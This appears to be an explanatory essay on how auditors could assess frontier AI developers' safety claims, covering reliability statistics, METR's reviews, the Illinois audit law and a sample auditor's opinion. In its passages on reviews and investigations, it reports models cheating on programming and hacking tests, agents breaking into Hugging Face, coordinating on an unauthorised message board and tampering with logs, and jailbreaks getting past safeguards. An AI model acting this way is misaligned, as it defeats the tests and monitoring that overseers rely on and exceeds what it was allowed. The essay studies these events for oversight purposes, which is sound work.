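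Strong earlier beliefs can produce a stronger conclusion, but that conclusion then rests mostly on the beliefs. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer tests software for 1,000 hours and concludes that it has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. To reach that conclusion, the observer must have put the chance at about 46% before the test.

A good track record is limited evidence that safeguards are sufficient. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A developer that had released eight models without severe misuse could claim a 90% chance that the ninth would also avoid it. Even this estimate assumes that the ninth model resembles the others, and a 10% chance of failure is very high if failure means a catastrophe.

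Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns, because testers tend to find the most common faults first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Ordinary users would almost never encounter such a fault, but attackers look for rare weaknesses. A fix can also introduce new faults. If a developer updates its filters every day, as in Clymer and colleagues' example, tests of last month's filters are only indirect evidence about today's.

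Backup safeguards help less, sometimes much less, when the same attacks defeat them all. Suppose each of two filters misses 5% of attacks. If they failed independently, 0.25% of attacks would get past both. If instead all the misses fall among the hardest tenth of attacks, each filter misses half of that tenth. If the filters fail independently within that tenth, a quarter of it gets past both. That is 2.5% of all attacks, ten times as many.

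Littlewood and Strigini also describe a cautious way to handle doubtful assumptions, which is to treat the system as failing whenever an assumption is false. If an auditor is 95% sure that a red team's requests represent real attacks, the cautious estimate of the chance of failure can't fall below 5%, no matter how many tests the safeguards pass.

One response to these limits is to depend less on the software. Under British nuclear guidelines at the time, no one could assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants needed separate safety mechanisms. An AI developer could similarly argue that society is prepared for some misuse, for example because defenders have already fixed the software flaws that a model could exploit.

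In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) concluded that the basic message of their earlier work was still valid. They added that they had never proposed one numerical limit for all software, because what an engineer can show depends on the system and the evidence. Faster computers had made huge numbers of tests feasible, but this shifted the doubt to whether the tests were trustworthy. AI developers face the same problem when they run automated attacks and use another AI model to judge the results, because even a million tests provide little evidence if the judge misses the successful attacks that matter.

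### Conservative Bayesian methods

The reply to Littlewood and Strigini came largely from their own research field. Bayesian statisticians start with a prior, a set of beliefs about the failure rate, and update it as results arrive. A full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, but experts can usually defend only one or two statements, such as "we are 90% sure that this component has no faults". *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains the conservative approach, which is to consider every prior that fits those statements and report the least favourable result.

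Let θ be the experts' confidence, before testing, that a component has no faults. If the component then passes a long series of independent tests, the worst-case chance that it will pass a second series of the same length is 2√θ / (1 + √θ).

| Confidence beforehand that there are no faults | Worst-case chance of an equally long clean run |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 48% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 90% | 97% |

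The method lets an engineer combine evidence from a component's design with evidence from running it, without assuming beliefs the engineer doesn't hold. A component with no faults will never fail, so if the engineer is 90% confident beforehand that it has none, the worst-case chance of a clean run stays above 90% even over a much longer period. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako (2025) derives further worst-case results for future operation without failure, and his 2022 work extends the method to tests that aren't independent.

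But the first row of the table shows that Littlewood and Strigini's point still holds. Without any justified confidence beforehand, clean tests guarantee nothing in the worst case. This is a serious limitation for AI, because few people would claim that a model's filters have no faults. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it wrote that it is "likely impossible to completely prevent universal jailbreaks".

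The method could still help with simpler safeguards. Engineers can inspect the code that blocks a banned account or takes a model offline, and might reasonably be 90% sure that it has no faults. An auditor could then use repeated tests to support a stronger conclusion about that code than about the filters.

### Confidence in the whole argument

A safety case can be much less certain than any of its parts. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) studied a fragment of an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. All seven parts of the fragment had to be true, so a developer would need to be 99.3% confident in each part to be 95% confident in the conclusion. The researchers expect that level of confidence to be very hard to reach where a part depends on judgments about the future.

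Clymer and colleagues' safety case has about eleven claims at its lowest level, so by the same arithmetic, 95% confidence in each would give only about 57% confidence in the whole case. That may be too harsh, since a developer that makes cautious estimates throughout can be slightly wrong about one of them without undermining the case. But cautious estimates wouldn't make up for being wrong about a claim such as "this is the only kind of misuse that matters".

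*Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate measures of confidence to create an illusion of rigour. Barrett and colleagues propose having several AI models act as a panel of experts, so that outsiders can repeat the estimate. Repeating it would expose a made-up figure, but not a mistake that all the models share. Carmakers and aircraft manufacturers have standards that specify how much checking a given level of risk requires, but AI developers have no equivalent.

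An auditor may learn more by asking where an argument is weakest than by asking for a single percentage. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask the developer which parts it considers weakest, ideally after forming their own view. The auditor can then start with any differences between the two lists.

### A judgment revised

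A developer's view of which safeguards are sufficient can change. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic announced that its safeguards for Fable 5 were "robust enough for a general release". For earlier models, it had blocked only a narrow range of requests related to biological weapons. In the same announcement, it said it was "no longer certain that blocking this narrow selection is enough", so it had Fable 5 pass most biology and chemistry requests to a less capable model.

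Anthropic's reasons were that it was concerned about well-resourced malicious actors and that models had become better at real scientific work. It did not cite anyone defeating the old filters as a reason. In the uplift model, the estimates of the attackers and of the AI's usefulness to them had changed, so filters that used to be sufficient might no longer be. An auditor who only retested the filters would have missed these changes.

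In August, Anthropic partly reversed this revision by narrowing the restrictions. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of biology requests passed to the other model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. That figure shows that the change helped legitimate users, but an auditor would also want to know how many harmful requests the narrower filters still caught.

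Cybersecurity led to an open dispute. Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's protections. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argued that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall the model. Anthropic later reported that less capable models could find the same software flaws.

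The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new filter blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also flagged harmless requests more often. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong.

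Nobody found a universal jailbreak before or during the suspension. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether a lesser failure made the safeguards insufficient, and they had no agreed standard for deciding. An auditor could have confirmed Anthropic's test results on 9 June and still had no basis for predicting the government's decision.

Anthropic and industry partners have since drafted a scale for rating how serious a bypass is. One of its four factors is how much the bypass adds to what attackers can already do with existing tools. Anthropic explains that a bypass that reveals a particular software flaw could therefore rate as serious when nobody else can find the flaw, and score zero once every scanner detects it. So a judgment that safeguards are sufficient can go out of date even if neither the model nor its safeguards change.

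The episode also provides evidence on the response times in Clymer and colleagues' safety case. Anthropic began withdrawing the models on the day of the order and had a tested fix within 18 days, both well inside the safety case's one-month limit. But Anthropic was responding to a government order, and a company might act more slowly on its own estimate of rising risk.

### Which links an auditor could assure

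An auditor of a safety case like Clymer and colleagues' could reach very different conclusions on its parts.

| Link | Assurance an auditor might give | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The developer tested the safeguards it released and reported the results correctly | Reasonable | Logs and settings exist, and the auditor can repeat a sample |
| The expected harm follows from the inputs | Reasonable | The auditor can recalculate it |
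| The developer responded within a month in drills and past incidents | Reasonable | The auditor can check the times |
| Known kinds of attack will remain as slow as in the tests for the next three months | Limited, or reasonable with a good record of similar estimates | Attackers may combine or improve known methods |
| The test requests and the red team are fair stand-ins for real attacks and attackers | Limited | The evidence is mostly expert judgment |
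| The estimates of attackers' numbers, patience and likely harm have a reasonable basis | Limited at most, and none where evidence is very thin | Few comparable cases exist |
| Nobody will find a new way past the safeguards | None | It depends on what attackers discover |
| The accepted level of harm is the right one | None | It is a decision about values |

The links in the middle of the table can decide whether the developer meets its limit. In the worked example, the developer estimated that 5% of attackers would persist for 120 days, and an auditor might have little evidence for that exact figure. But the extra harm would reach the limit only if 11% persisted (50 × 11% × 2% − 0.01 = 0.1). The auditor could ask the developer to publish the 11% alongside its estimate, then check whether the true figure could be that high, which is easier than checking whether 5% is right. A developer whose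 estimate was 10% would have much less room for error.

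## What outside reviewers of AI developers have concluded

Outside reviewers have examined some developers' safety judgments using documents the public can't see. METR has published several such reviews, which show what conclusions careful reviewers are willing to endorse. None is an assurance engagement in the accountants' sense, because METR did not work to a stated level of assurance or to agreed criteria for phrases like "very low risk".

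A reviewer's conclusion can cover facts (what the developer did or what happened), reasoning (whether the evidence supports the developer's claim) or the outcome (whether the risk is low). The reviewer can word it positively, as in "we agree", or negatively, as in "we found no evidence". Some reviewers reach no conclusion on the developer's claim.

### Anthropic's pilot sabotage report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed whether the company's models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage people's work, for example by planting hidden flaws in code or poisoning the training data of later models. It concluded that the risk of such actions contributing substantially to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible".

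METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes about ten weeks of work. METR's staff read the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, samples of test data, and the evidence Anthropic used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its capability thresholds. They also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions their conclusion would depend on, including that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability.

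In one of its answers, Anthropic said that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to write harmless-looking reasoning while doing something else. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR would probably not have found this problem without access to Anthropic's staff.

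METR agreed that "catastrophic sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is low". It also graded 16 claims, agreeing with 14 and mostly agreeing with the other two, which were that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR thought the model might act on bad goals or recognise tests by something like instinct, without writing anything down. It considered this unlikely to lead to significant sabotage, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

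METR disclosed the limits of its review. It could interview only one employee to check Anthropic's answers and was not allowed to publish those answers. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

METR's conclusion is positive and covers the outcome as well as the reasoning, which is more than an accountant would sign off on for a forecast. But it is unclear exactly what METR agreed with. METR describes the risk as "low" in the review's summary and "very low" in a later passage without defining either term, so two readers could infer quite different levels of risk.

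### OpenAI's open-weight model

OpenAI released the weights of its model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Anyone can retrain a model once its weights are public, so before the release OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI concluded that even the retrained versions did not reach its High threshold. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), the company's paper on these tests, acknowledges that the release "may contribute a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities".

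The tests were expensive, so OpenAI invited outsiders to review its methods and results rather than repeat the tests. The review took several weeks. METR received an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts of tests on a different model, o4-mini (METR, 2025). OpenAI would consider only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine.

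METR did not conclude whether the model was below the threshold or evaluate "the merits of releasing its weights". Its review covers only the part of the reasoning that concerns test methods.

Even within this narrow scope, OpenAI did not tell METR what test score would make a model count as High, a gap that an auditor would consider serious. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten experts on three of four biology tests, so the fourth, ProtocolQA, seemed especially important in making that decision. When METR asked what score would count, OpenAI replied that it made such decisions through a holistic process. When METR asked again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. METR could therefore help OpenAI measure the model better, but could not check the results against those thresholds.

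OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's text before publication. It asked METR to remove a passage comparing a confidential draft of the paper with the published version. METR did so, and reports that its conclusions did not change.

### Two reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic claimed that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by misaligned actions of its model Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". METR reviewed this claim for about three weeks, read Anthropic's unredacted report and asked the company more than two dozen questions. METR agreed with the overall claim in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), but had more doubts about the details than in 2025. It fully agreed with nine of 15 claims, mostly agreed with five, and was uncertain about one.

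The uncertain claim was that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR knew of bad behaviour that those tests had missed, though none of it was severe. For example, the model cheated in more than 10% of runs on one of METR's sets of long programming tasks. METR concluded that Anthropic might have missed other behaviour too.

METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks "without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations". Auditors similarly use later events to check accounting estimates. A few weeks without major incidents are decent evidence against frequent or dramatic failures, but much weaker evidence against a model that behaves well until it has a better opportunity to misbehave.

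METR's next review concerned the risk that Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic called this risk very low as well. In the original review, published in May, METR (2026) wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". METR still agreed with the conclusion, because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

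For its main evidence, Anthropic surveyed 16 employees on whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Three said this was likely and two said it was already possible. After contacting those five, Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

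METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), updated to account for corrections Anthropic was expected to make, still finds the evidence inadequate. The lowest option in the employee survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 40% would have chosen the same option as someone who thought it was 0.1%, so even 16 identical answers couldn't show that the chance was very low. METR also objects that AI could greatly speed up research without replacing researchers entirely, for instance if people still chose the direction of the work and AI did the rest.

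METR judged the reasoning and the outcome separately, which is useful to readers. An American accountant who found a significant assumption in a forecast unsupported would have to give an adverse opinion, and readers would not learn whether the accountant still thought the profit figure was about right. However, the months of public use came after the release, so a reviewer reporting beforehand would have had only Anthropic's inadequate evidence and perhaps some tests of its own.

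Anthropic could have vetoed publication of either 2026 review but did not. It also let METR say publicly that each review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if one had never appeared. METR wants developers' control over future reviews to cover only redactions. Outside review was not yet routine. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that when Anthropic published its next Risk Report in August 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review but had not done so.

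### Investigations and measurements

Reviewers have been more definite about past events. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reproduces part of their report, says they spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary of the *Brief independent investigation* that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours, agents had developed a way to cheat on every task in the hacking test they were taking. The investigators could make these findings of fact without deciding whether a risk was acceptable.

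METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), an automated summary, METR reported no observations of long-term power-seeking goals in production or training at any of the four companies. The summary says METR also acknowledged that monitoring had predictable gaps and that developers might have tuned their models to existing detection methods. The value of the finding on power-seeking depends on how likely the companies were to notice such goals.

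Even factual findings can depend on the criteria used to score them. In June 2026, METR estimated the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. eWeek (2026) reports that, for the same behaviour, the estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

| METR's work | What it examined | Main conclusion | Form | Covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
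| Pilot sabotage review, 2025 | Whether sabotage risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low | Agrees that it is low | Positive | Reasoning and outcome |
| gpt-oss review, 2025 | How OpenAI tested the retrained model | Recommendations, with no view on release | Neither | Reasoning |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage review, 2026 | Whether sabotage risk is very low | Agrees, with doubts about several supporting claims | Positive | Reasoning and outcome |
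| Automated research review, 2026 | Whether the risk of catastrophe is very low | Evidence inadequate, but agrees with the claim | Positive on the outcome, unfavourable on the evidence | Reasoning and outcome, separately |
| Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | Agents used inside four companies | No long-term power-seeking goals observed | Negative | Facts |
| Hugging Face investigation, 2026 | What OpenAI's agents did | Agents cooperated on an unauthorised message board | Positive | Facts |

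METR's three positive conclusions about outcomes all concern models that it considered limited in important ways. In 2026, it also relied on evidence from public use. These conclusions don't show that a reviewer could reach the same conclusion about a much more capable model before its release.

### What deeper access can and cannot do

Brundage and colleagues wrote a sample conclusion for each of their four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, after three weeks of testing, the auditors write that "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". At level 2, they have reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. At level 3, they confirm from records of computing power that there were no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. At level 4, they confirm that the company kept to agreed restrictions on further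 training, even allowing for attempts to evade the checks.

All four conclusions are about past or present facts. The auditors are much harder to fool at higher levels, but they do not conclude at any level that safeguards are sufficient or that attackers will fail. The level 1 example comes closest to such a claim, because it concerns what the system can do, and it is the only one worded negatively.

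Four samples don't prove that auditors could never say more, and Brundage and colleagues also want auditors at level 3 to verify every material part of a safety case. Still, their choice of examples fits what access can reveal. An auditor who can open every file will catch more false statements about what the files contain, but the files don't record attacks that haven't happened yet.

Suppose a safety claim is true only if the developer's records are accurate and attackers behave as assumed for the next six months. An auditor is 80% confident in the records with light access and 99% confident with deep access, but only 70% confident in the assumption about attackers. If the two are independent, deep access raises confidence in the whole claim from 56% to 69%, and even perfect access could not raise it above 70%.

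Deep access can also change the 70% estimate. An auditor who reads internal incident reports, or compares the developer's past predictions with what happened, will have a better-informed view of attackers. But the auditor's new estimate might be lower than 70%, and it will never reach 99% if the developer has little experience with such a capable model.

### Monitoring the assumptions

Brundage and colleagues have a good reply to this, which is that an audit conclusion shouldn't stand unchanged for a year. Auditors would list the assumptions behind each conclusion, monitor the ones that change quickly, and automatically downgrade or withdraw the conclusion when an assumption fails. They then wouldn't need to know that an assumption will hold, as long as somebody notices soon enough when it doesn't.

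More frequent checks can greatly reduce how often people use a jailbreak before the developer finds it. Suppose a new jailbreak starts to work on a random day, and ten people a day use it until the developer finds out. With yearly checks, the jailbreak goes unnoticed for six months on average, and people use it about 1,825 times. With checks every 30 days, they use it about 150 times, and with daily checks, about five times.

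The daily check helps only if it can detect the jailbreak. Some assumptions show visible signs when they fail, such as a rise in harmful requests that get answers, but others don't. For example, a developer that assumes no customer is using its model to plan a biological attack may not discover its mistake until the attack happens. Models can also interfere with monitoring. Greenblatt reports that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs during the July incident, so a monitor that relied on those logs might have missed the problem.

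Someone also has to be able to act on the warnings that monitoring produces, and OpenAI couldn't take back gpt-oss after people had downloaded its weights. With such a model, the auditor could learn from monitoring that the audit opinion was out of date, but this might not reduce the harm. Brundage and colleagues also acknowledge that experts have not yet agreed on how large a change should trigger a new assessment.

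They describe level 4 as the point at which auditors would quickly detect the failure of any crucial assumption, "before significant harm could occur". That is also a prediction, since it assumes detection will always be faster than harm, but it is easier to test than a prediction about attackers. The developer could stage failures without warning its monitoring staff, and the auditor could record how many the staff caught and how quickly. If they caught 19 of 20 within a day, the auditor could report that result as a fact. Readers would still have to judge whether real failures would resemble the staged ones.

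### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. It requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent third party every year to audit its "compliance with the requirements of this Section", starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The audit is required whether or not the developer is about to release anything. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026) describes the law as forcing companies to "prove their most powerful systems are safe" before release, but the audit section contains no such requirement.

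Section 10 requires a developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. The lead auditor must sign the report, and the developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy. This prevents the developer from suppressing an unfavourable report, as Anthropic could have done with METR's.

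The Act does not directly require the auditor to judge whether the framework or the safeguards are adequate. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including how it reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before deploying a model. An auditor can check that the description exists and that the developer followed it. A developer could set its capability threshold so high that no model would reach it for years, follow its framework, and still receive a favourable report.

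But the audit may still involve adequacy, because Section 10 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with the same exception as in California for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The audit covers compliance with the whole section, so an auditor might have to consider whether a public claim such as "our safeguards are sufficient" was misleading and, if so, whether it was reasonable at the time. That would be close to giving an opinion on the claim's basis. Auditors may prefer to leave this to the attorney general as a legal question, but the Act doesn't make clear whether they can.

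The Act also doesn't specify a level of assurance. Audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the Act doesn't say which ones. In the United States, "generally accepted auditing standards" usually refers to the rules for auditing company accounts, which call for reasonable assurance. The duty to report whether the developer complied also suggests a positive conclusion, because "nothing has come to our attention" doesn't quite answer that question. Until a regulator or court settles the matter, two auditors could do very different amounts of work and both write "substantially complied". The Act requires each report to describe the audit's methods, so readers should at least be able to see the difference.

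### Compliance reviews

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a compliance review, which assesses whether a company follows its framework, and an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the way the company carries it out are good enough to control the risks. The paper is about voluntary compliance reviews. The Illinois audit is mostly a compulsory compliance review, but it also covers the rule on misleading statements.

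They suggest three ways to assess compliance. A reviewer can apply the framework's text as it stands, turn it into a list of specific controls and check each one, or turn it into a set of processes and grade how mature each is. For example, a promise to "test models before deployment" might become the control "the release system blocks any model without a signed test report". The control is much easier to check, but someone has to decide whether it captures what the promise meant.

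Compliance can be disputed even when the facts are clear. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a 2026 blog post, compared Anthropic's public statements with version 3.0 of its policy. Anthropic had given a small group of outside customers early access to Mythos. The post argued that this might count as a public deployment, in which case the policy required Anthropic to publish a discussion of the model's risks immediately. An auditor with full access to Anthropic's records would still have had to decide what "public deployment" meant.

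Homewood and colleagues expect compliance reviews to make companies follow their frameworks more closely, partly because people tend to work more carefully when they expect an audit. They also warn that an inaccurate review could create a false sense of security. An accurate review could too, if readers assume a framework is adequate because the company complies with it, and the PYMNTS description suggests some will.

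### Finding qualified auditors

The Act requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts on frontier model safety. The CPA Practice Advisor column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* credits Illinois as the first American government to require outside checks on AI companies' safety claims, but objects that the law leaves open who will perform them.

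Large accounting firms know how to test controls and sign opinions, but they have little experience with AI capability tests. Evaluation organisations like METR understand capability tests but have little experience with formal audits, and their technical expertise also has gaps. METR wrote that it had not deeply investigated one of Anthropic's arguments about automated research because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. For a more ambitious review, Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing one of the four largest accounting firms with an evaluation organisation.

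Requiring auditors to be independent makes the shortage worse. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies they would audit. They would bar lead auditors from owning such shares but let other team members take part if they disclose their holdings. The Illinois Act prohibits financial interests between developers and auditors, as well as payment that depends on the audit's result. It lets developers choose and pay their auditors, who may worry about losing next year's work if their report is unfavourable.

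Cost is probably a smaller obstacle than staffing. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. The Act requires audits only of frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million audit would cost any of them less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

Developers also have to trust the auditors they hire. Homewood and colleagues describe a case in which someone found a weakness during a security compliance review and later used it to access data stored by the bank Capital One. The Illinois Act lets developers respond to such risks by restricting the notes auditors take or requiring them to work on site. Those restrictions could also make it harder for an auditor to keep the evidence that another auditor would need to check their opinion.

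## What an honest opinion would say

An auditor can write a useful opinion on the claims "the model is below the threshold" and "the safeguards are sufficient" without predicting the future. The opinion needs separate conclusions on whether the developer ran its tests and reported them accurately, whether its claims follow from the results and the stated assumptions, and whether those assumptions have a reasonable basis, because the evidence for each is different. The auditor should also say plainly that these conclusions do not rule out serious harm.

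### An invented developer

Fenwick AI, an invented developer, makes two claims about its new model, Fenwick 3.

Claim A is that the model is below the company's threshold for cyberattacks. Fenwick's framework sets the threshold at solving 50% of a defined kind of hacking task, by any method available to outsiders in the next six months. Fenwick 3 solved 44 of 200 test tasks, or 22%. The company adds the same safety margin as in the earlier 38% example (7 points for sampling error, 5 for better elicitation and 6 for new tools), which brings the total to 40%.

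Claim B is that the safeguards against biological misuse are sufficient, which the framework defines as the model adding at most 0.1 expected cases of severe harm a year, or one every ten years. Fenwick uses the figures from the earlier example of patient attackers, with 50 serious attempts a year. The model adds 0.04 expected cases a year while attackers use known methods, and 0.29 while they can copy a faster published one. Fenwick expects someone to publish such a method once a year, and expects to block it within 30 days. Its estimate for the whole year is therefore (335 × 0.04 + 30 × 0.29) / 365, or about 0.06 cases.

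### The model opinion

The following report is an illustration.

> **Independent auditor's report to readers of the Fenwick 3 safety report**
>
> We examined two claims that Fenwick AI made on 1 March 2027 about the released version of Fenwick 3, under version 2 of its safety framework.
>
> Claim A: The model is below the cyberattack threshold. This means that nobody outside the company could get it to solve 50% of the framework's hacking tasks before 1 September 2027.
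>
> Claim B: The safeguards against biological misuse are sufficient. This means that the model adds at most 0.1 expected cases of severe harm a year.
>
> Fenwick AI chose these limits and is responsible for both claims and for the assumptions in the schedule. We treated an error as material if it changed the test score by 2 points or the harm estimate by 0.01.
>
> 1. Test results (higher level of assurance, known as "reasonable"). In our opinion, Fenwick AI ran the tests its framework requires on the released version and reported the results accurately, in all material respects. We are substantially more sure of this than of conclusion 3.
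>
> 2. Reasoning (higher level). In our opinion, both claims follow from the test results if the assumptions in the schedule hold.
>
> 3. Assumptions (lower level, known as "limited"). Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the assumptions lacked a reasonable basis on 1 March 2027. We are substantially less sure of this than of conclusions 1 and 2, because there is little evidence about future attackers and tools.
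>
> 4. What we have not concluded. We have not concluded that the assumptions will prove true, that the model is safe, or that no serious harm will occur. We give no view on whether Fenwick AI chose the right limits.
>
> 5. When this report expires. It expires on 1 September 2027, or earlier if:
>
> - Fenwick AI retrains the model or weakens a safeguard
> - anyone gets the model to solve more than 33% of the 200 test tasks
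> - a published method of getting past the safeguards works for more than 30 days, or someone publishes a second one
> - Fenwick AI detects 40 serious attempts at biological misuse after 1 March 2027.
>
> Fenwick AI has agreed to tell us about any such event within two days, and to mark this report as expired wherever it has published it.
>
> Signed on 15 March 2027

The schedule lists the most sensitive assumption first under each claim.

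| Claim | Assumption | Fenwick's estimate | The claim fails at about |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Points that new tools will add by 1 September | 6 | 16 |
| A | Points that better elicitation would add | 5 | 15 |
| B | Serious attempts a year | 50 | 80 |
| B | Attackers who would persist for 120 days | 5% | 9% |
| B | Days needed to block a faster published method | 30 | 88 |

### Why the opinion has these parts

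An ISAE 3400 report on a financial forecast already separates the assumptions from the calculations and includes a warning that results may differ. The Fenwick opinion adds several parts, each of which prevents a particular mistake.

The stated limit stops readers from judging "sufficient" by their own idea of acceptable risk. A regulator who considers 0.1 too high can say so without disputing the auditor's work.

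Without the schedule, readers might think that the tests alone had settled the claims. Its last column shows what would change the conclusion. An insurer that expects 100 serious attempts a year can see that it should not rely on claim B, even if it accepts everything else. Each row changes one assumption and holds the others at Fenwick's estimates, so the schedule should also give at least one combined case. With 65 attempts a year and 7% of attackers persisting, for example, the extra harm is slightly above the limit of 0.1, although neither figure alone would push it over.

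The schedule ranks the estimates by how far each would have to be wrong, as a proportion, before the claim failed, not by how likely each is to be wrong. An estimate of attackers' numbers could easily be 60% too low, while the 30-day estimate might be more reliable because it comes from a long series of drills. Fenwick should therefore also publish a plausible range for each assumption. If the value at which the claim fails is well inside that range, the claim is poorly supported, even though the estimate may be a fair best guess.

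Conclusion 3 covers the kind of support that a reader would expect behind "we believe" under *Omnicare*. It is dated 1 March because the auditor is judging what Fenwick knew, or should have known, when it made the claims. The signature is dated later because the PCAOB tells accountants to date a report on the day they complete their procedures. Readers can tell from the signature date which evidence the auditor could have considered, and won't blame the auditor for missing a jailbreak discovered in May.

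Under guidance from Australia's AUASB, the size of error that matters is the same for limited and reasonable assurance. With limited assurance, the auditor is less likely to have found such an error. The definition of a material error keeps readers from thinking that the auditor accepted bigger errors at the lower level.

### Expiry dates and events

In the standard American report on a forecast, the accountant states, "We have no responsibility to update this report" for later events. This is fair to the accountant, who can't follow a client's business forever, but someone who finds the report a year later has to work out whether it still applies. The Fenwick report has an expiry date and lists events that would end it sooner, in line with the proposal from Brundage and colleagues that audit conclusions should lapse when their assumptions fail.

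The events need to be chosen carefully. The 33% is the measured 22% plus the allowances for elicitation and new tools, so a higher score would mean that at least one allowance was too small. The model would still be well below the 50% threshold, which leaves time for a new assessment before anyone reaches it.

For attempts at misuse, a count of 40 in six months would be a better trigger than anything above 25, which is half the 50 that Fenwick expects in a year. If attempts are independent and the estimate is exactly right, chance alone would push the count above 25 nearly half the time. A count of 40 would be very unlikely by chance, and it matches the yearly rate of 80 at which claim B fails.

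Fenwick would be the first to know about most of these events, and might be tempted not to look for them. If it stopped monitoring for misuse, it would never detect 40 attempts. The auditor should insist on access to the incident log until the report expires, and should count switching off the monitoring as weakening a safeguard. Even then, attempts that Fenwick fails to notice can't end the report.

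### When an assumption is unreasonable or impossible to evaluate

Suppose the auditor finds that Fenwick's own incident log contradicts its estimate of 50 attempts a year. The auditor would replace conclusions 2 and 3 for claim B with an adverse opinion:

> Fenwick AI assumes there will be 50 serious attempts a year. Its incident log records 60 in the six months before the claim, and the company gave us no good reason to expect fewer. In our opinion, this assumption does not provide a reasonable basis for claim B. Fenwick AI has not shown that its safeguards are sufficient.

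At 120 attempts a year, Fenwick's formula gives about 0.15 extra cases, which is above the company's limit. But the auditor has found only that Fenwick's claim is unsupported, not that 0.15 is a better forecast. The PCAOB requires an accountant who gives an adverse opinion to state all the substantive reasons for it, so Fenwick couldn't correct this estimate and then learn that the auditor had held back a second objection.

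In another case, the auditor can't evaluate an assumption at all and has to disclaim an opinion:

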